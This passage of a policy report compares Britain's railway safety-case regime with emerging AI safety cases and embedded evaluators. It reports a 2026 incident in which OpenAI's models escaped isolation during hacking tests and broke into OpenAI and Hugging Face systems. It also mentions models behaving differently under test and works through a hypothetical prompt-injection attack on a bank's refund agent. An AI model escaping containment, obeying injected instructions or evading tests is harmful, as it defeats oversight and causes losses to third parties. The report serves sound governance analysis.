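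Kemp wants anyone planning to restructure an industry to carry out "safety due diligence" first, tracing who would take over each responsibility and whether they could handle it. For a large organisation, he says, this might be as big a job as a safety case for a new activity. The Health and Safety Commission attempted something similar in its 1993 study, which led to the safety case regime.

### Accident rates before and after privatisation

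If splitting up the railway made it much more dangerous, accident figures should show it. The most careful test is *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007). British Rail's accident rates had been falling for decades, so fewer accidents on the private railway would prove little on their own. Evans therefore fitted a trend to British Rail's record from 1967, extended it past privatisation, and compared it with what happened in the nine or ten years to 2003. The figures below come from his later summary in the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010).

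| Type of accident | Actual number | Expected on British Rail's trend | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 9 | 10.8 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, excluding trespassers | 209 | 319 | −110 | 26 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 28 | 43.5 | −15.5 | 11.4 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal (including metros) | 915 | 1,146 | −231 | 55 |

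Every category was below the trend except deaths in train collisions and derailments. Chance is an unlikely explanation only when a difference is at least about twice its standard error, and two of the four differences are that large. Collisions and derailments caused 59 deaths, against an expected 39.6, because Ladbroke Grove alone killed 31 people. The standard error is 28.9, so that excess could easily be chance.

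Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, calls the results strong evidence that privatisation did not make safety worse, though he does not claim that it improved safety. His conclusion seems right for the more common accidents, but it is too strong for fatal crashes like Hatfield, which were too few to show whether safety got worse. Within two standard errors either side of the difference, the figures are compatible with about eight more fatal crashes in ten years than British Rail would have had.

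The journalist Christian Wolmar argued in 2001, from detailed histories of the Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield crashes, that neither would have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible but points out that the method is biased, because it leaves out the crashes that British Rail would have had instead, which nobody can list. There would probably have been some, since the Clapham crash happened under British Rail.

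We also cannot tell from these figures whether safety cases worked, because the new companies, the safety cases and the extra regulation all arrived at about the same time. Perhaps fragmentation made the railway more dangerous and safety cases made up for it, or perhaps neither had much effect and better equipment led to the improvement.

### The Yellow Book

The 1994 Regulations listed what a safety case had to contain but gave no method for working out whether a risk was low enough. In 1996 Railtrack issued guidance on this, *Engineering Safety Management*, which engineers knew as the Yellow Book. Issue 3, published in 2000, dealt with projects such as new signalling or a new type of train, and set out seven stages of analysis.

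Suppose that a project is installing new controls at a level crossing. All the numbers here are invented.

1. **Identify the hazards.** One is that the barriers rise while a train is still coming.
2. **Analyse the causes.** Engineers estimate from possible equipment faults and maintenance errors that this will happen once in 50 years.
3. **Analyse the consequences.** In one case out of ten, a train hits a car. That makes one collision in 500 years.
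4. **Estimate the losses.** A collision kills 1.5 people on average, so the hazard causes 0.003 deaths a year. At £2 million for each death prevented, the loss is £6,000 a year.
5. **Look for options.** The project could add a second train detector for £60,000, or replace the crossing with a bridge for £3 million.
6. **Work out what each option would achieve.** The detector would halve the risk, saving £3,000 a year, or £75,000 over 25 years. With the detector in place, a bridge would save the other £75,000.
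7. **Show that the risk is ALARP.** The detector is worth more than it costs, so the project fits it. The bridge would cost 40 times its benefit, which is grossly disproportionate, so the project rejects it and records why.

The project also has to check that it has met the relevant standards and any other limits on risk, even if the calculation supports its decision. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can see which number to dispute. If the barriers would fail once in five years, for example, the bridge would cost only four times its benefit, and the project would need a better argument for rejecting it. Many of the safety cases that Cullen criticised contained nothing like this for a reader to check.

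The method works best when somebody is proposing a definite change. Rail cracking built up over decades through changes that each looked harmless, and the rail at Welham Green was a maintenance matter, which issue 3 was not meant to cover. Issue 4, which the Rail Safety and Standards Board published in 2007, extended the guidance to maintenance. It also told organisations to co-ordinate their safety work with others whose activities affected the same risks. There is no good reason to think issue 4 would have prevented Hatfield if it had come out ten years earlier, because the people involved already knew about the hazard and the remedy.

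The Yellow Book was guidance, so a company had to follow it only if a contract or its own procedures required it. Engineers used it widely on British signalling and engineering projects and adopted it on some railways abroad. It is not known whether those projects had fewer accidents as a result.

The Board withdrew the Yellow Book in 2012, by which time a European regulation, the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, covered much of the same material. Under that method, a company planning a significant change can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the change with a similar system already known to be safe, or estimating the risk directly. The method applies to changes in a company's organisation as well as its equipment, if they could affect the running or maintenance of the railway. In 2013 some of the engineers behind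 the Yellow Book published a successor for use in any country, *international Engineering Safety Management*, which kept much of the original approach.

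## Applying the railway's experience to AI safety cases

A British train company needed an accepted safety case before it could carry passengers. AI developers can release a model without one, though several now write similar documents voluntarily and have begun to let outsiders examine their work.

### Who writes AI safety cases

An AI safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In 2024 two groups of researchers, one led by Joshua Clymer and the other by Marie Buhl, proposed borrowing the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl's group urged developers to start writing and sharing safety cases at once, and warned that both developers and regulators would have to build the capacity to review them. The group's proposal covered companies that train the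 most capable ("frontier") models, but not those that build products on them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began researching safety cases the same year. Its researchers have since written templates, including one for arguing that a model is not capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought safety cases into their safety policies.

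In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It expects that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

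The law requires less than this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to a safety case. Before releasing a model that could cause large-scale harm, a signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but it does not have to wait for the Office to agree. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that matches its practices to both sets of rules.

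Acceptance therefore mostly happens inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The company can also change the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was doing so after its model Astra had come close to the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI may have good reasons for the rewrite, but Railtrack could not amend the 1994 Regulations when it had trouble meeting them.

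People who write about AI safety cases usually cite nuclear power, aviation and cars. They mention railways, if at all, only in lists of industries. None of the works named here uses Britain's privatised railway as a precedent for AI, so the comparison below is this report's own.

### Complaints about the documents

Feakins and his co-authors work at the University of York, which has a long tradition of research on safety cases, and they think AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the method. Engineers in established industries start the safety case when design starts and maintain it until the system is retired, while AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end, to justify a release. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They also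 found a template that included evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Railway experience supports them on most of this. Cullen made the same complaint about descriptions without arguments. They also reject other researchers' suggestion that arguments about company culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They are surely right, since signal SN109 went unchanged for six years because nobody convened a committee. They are less convincing when they oppose turning well-tested arguments into fixed standards, because the rule that made railways fit TPWS, the automatic braking system, by a set date probably did more good than any safety case.

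Other critics doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. An author who must show that a system is safe has a reason to stop looking for signs that it is not. Bowen and colleagues worry that under a safety case regime a developer needs only one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop".

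Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms apply more to the AI versions than to the original method. Done properly, a safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, and they call a badly done one "paper safety". Britain's Ministry of Defence, whose standard Bowen's group cites, expects work on safety to continue until equipment goes out of service.

This is a good defence of the method, but a weaker defence of how developers are likely to use it. All three companies involved in the Ladbroke Grove crash held accepted safety cases. If paper safety was common on a railway with inspectors and criminal penalties, developers writing voluntary documents will probably produce some too. Greenblatt's worry is a reason to have someone other than the author look for the missing evidence.

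### Outside review

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for letting outside reviewers work inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such testing misses harm during the developer's own use of the model and reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy it runs. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

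An accident in 2026 supported Apollo's argument, since it happened too early for a test of the finished model to prevent it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

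In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and sets out conditions for independence, including that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company.

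METR published its first two reports under this arrangement on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk of AI automating AI research, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. Readers get METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

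OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

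Apollo will assess four claims that would make a reasonable outline for a safety case:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way towards it, someone could detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if nobody could have noticed an attempt. An argument in a safety case would make that dependence explicit.

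Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A similar condition would have been awkward for Hidden, who found out how technicians at Clapham really left their old wires largely by asking them. Apollo is at least allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

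None of these reviewers can refuse acceptance. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Gyges, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The point about authority is correct, and METR itself discloses the social ties. But the Railway Inspectorate had legal authority at Paddington, and that was not enough. METR has no such powers, but it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold, which is useful even though nobody has to act on it.

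Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic adds that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

### A bank's agent under the 1994 rules

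All these reviews examine developers, but much of the risk arises when other businesses put a developer's model to use. Suppose a developer trains a model, a cloud company hosts it, and a bank uses it as an agent to handle disputed card payments. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and pays refunds of up to £500 without asking anyone.

If the 1994 rules were applied to AI, the developer would best fit Railtrack's role, because every customer depends on its model. It would write a safety case covering training, testing and safeguards, and submit it to a regulator for acceptance. A bank that used the model to run an agent would write a safety case for the agent and send it to the developer. The cloud company, like a maintenance contractor, would not need its own safety case, but the developer's safety case would have to explain how the developer supervised it.

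The developer would judge only the bank procedures that affected the developer's own legal duties. It would want to know that the bank guarded its passwords and did not use the model to write malware. It would have little reason to ask about the refund limit, because the bank would bear the loss from a mistaken refund.

Now suppose that fraudsters hide instructions in their messages telling the agent to pay them, an attack called prompt injection. The bank receives two such messages a day, and the model ignores the instructions in 99 out of 100. An average of 7.3 attacks a year succeed, at £500 each, so the bank loses £3,650 a year. All the numbers here are invented.

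The developer then releases a new version that is better at most tasks but ignores only 95 out of 100 of these messages. That alone would multiply the loss by five. The bank, pleased with its agent, also raises the refund limit to £20,000, which alone would multiply the loss by 40. Together the two changes multiply the loss by 200, to £730,000 a year.

Each company's decision looked sensible from its own position. The developer knew the model's failure rate and the bank knew the limit, but the 1994 rules would not have required anyone to consider the two numbers together. The regulator would have had a copy of the bank's safety case but would not have had to approve it.

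If the cloud company switched off a filter that screened incoming messages, perhaps to make the service faster, the developer's test results would no longer apply to the system the bank was using. The cloud company might also hold the only full record of what the agent had done.

The developer could stop the agent by withdrawing the model, the cloud company by cutting off the service, and the bank by removing the agent's access to accounts. But stopping it would leave many of the bank's customers without replies and might oblige a supplier to pay compensation, so each company would have a reason to wait for better evidence or for someone else to act. Trains crossed the cracked rail at Hatfield at full speed in much the same circumstances.

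### The same agent under Cullen's arrangement

Under the arrangement Cullen favoured, an independent regulator would assess the whole of the bank's safety case and the whole of the developer's, and decide whether to accept each. The developer would have a conflict of interest in judging the bank's case, because it earns money every time the bank uses its model. The regulator would also have to ask about the refund limit. There might be two regulators, one that understood models and one that understood banks. Financial regulators already expect banks to manage the risks of technology they buy from others.

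The companies would also write agreements about the risks they share, and the developer and the bank would each list these in their safety cases. For this agent an agreement might look like this:

| Shared risk | Developer | Cloud company | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in messages | Discloses how often the model obeys them and how it measured this | Keeps the filter on | Tells the developer before raising the refund limit |
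| A new version of the model | Gives notice and repeats its tests | Runs only the version the bank has approved | Tests the new version with its own tools before switching |
| Wrong payments | Helps to find the cause | Keeps full records and shares them | Has someone on duty who can stop the agent at once |

Under this agreement, the bank would learn of the higher failure rate before adopting the new version, and could keep the limit at £500 or have a person check larger refunds. The agreement would still not protect the bank from a kind of attack that none of the three had thought of.

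Cullen's preference for accrediting contractors fits the cloud company less well. A track contractor worked for Railtrack, but the cloud company may sell its service directly to the bank, so it is unclear whether the developer or the bank should supervise it. The cloud company may also serve thousands of other customers who would all suffer from the same mistake, which is a good argument for making the largest cloud companies write their own safety cases.

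The bank also needs to know a good deal about the model to argue that its agent is safe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, conclude that customers would benefit from a "component" safety case for the model, which they could build into their own, and that frontier developers do not currently provide one. Feakins and his co-authors are wary of dividing safety cases into parts, because the parts interact. But they object to separating the stages of one developer's work, and a bank and a developer are already separate organisations. Cullen's combination of separate safety cases and written agreements seems the better approach here.

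### Where the comparison is weakest

Railway engineers mostly knew their hazards, including rail fatigue, and the industry counted signals passed at danger (SPADs), so an analyst could estimate the benefit of a safety measure. AI developers have much less information. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin, but no one can say how many serious accidents it will prevent, so the result of a cost-benefit test like the railway's would rest on very little evidence. METR had extensive access at Anthropic and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

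The hypothetical bank calculation is too simple for the same reason. It treats attacks as independent, like equipment faults, but a fraudster who finds a message that works will send it many times. Unlike a cracked rail, a model may also behave differently when someone is inspecting it.

The difference matters most for new dangers, such as a model that deliberately undermines its developer's controls. Many AI risks are more ordinary, and the comparison holds up fairly well for them. Engineers knew about prompt injection and weak isolation between computers well before 2026, and the railway's record is mainly one of companies failing to deal with hazards they already knew about.

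The railway's safety cases were also compulsory, whereas an AI company that dislikes its evaluators' terms can renegotiate them or decline to renew the agreement. The crashes of 1999 and 2000 show how a compulsory regime can fail, and a voluntary one might fail sooner or in other ways. One advantage of voluntary documents is that nobody has to write them to satisfy a narrow legal test, but a developer can still choose what to leave out.

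AI systems also change faster than railways. An AI developer might replace its model several times in the three years between the railway's reviews. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, published its review about sixteen weeks after the July date its conclusion applies to. A regulator that started from scratch with each new model would usually still be assessing it when the next one replaced it.

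The 1994 rule about resubmitting a safety case before a material change suits AI better. For the bank's agent, such a change might be a new model version, a new tool or a higher refund limit. Somebody would have to define "material" carefully, since the developer in the example thought its new version was just an improvement. OpenAI's proposal for documentation before a training run continues also ties the check to an event. Reviewers would also need to be present during the work, which is the best argument for embedding them.

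Railtrack's role is the hardest to carry over to AI, because Railtrack had a view of the whole network. AI has several developers and several large cloud companies, and a bank may use more than one of each. Competition lets a bank go elsewhere if it dislikes a developer's evidence, which First Great Western could not do with Railtrack. But no AI company can see everywhere a model is in use. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and cannot withdraw them afterwards.

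OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, deployers (companies such as the bank) and users each to secure the systems they control. This is sensible but incomplete, because the railway divided its duties in roughly the same way before anyone wrote agreements about the boundaries. The Hugging Face accident would be a hard case for the proposal. OpenAI controlled the models and Hugging Face controlled its own computers, but Hugging Face was not a party to the test that went wrong. A train could only reach track that its operator had arranged to use, so Railtrack at least knew whose safety cases to read together. An AI agent with an internet connection can reach companies that have never heard of it and have had no chance to sign an agreement.
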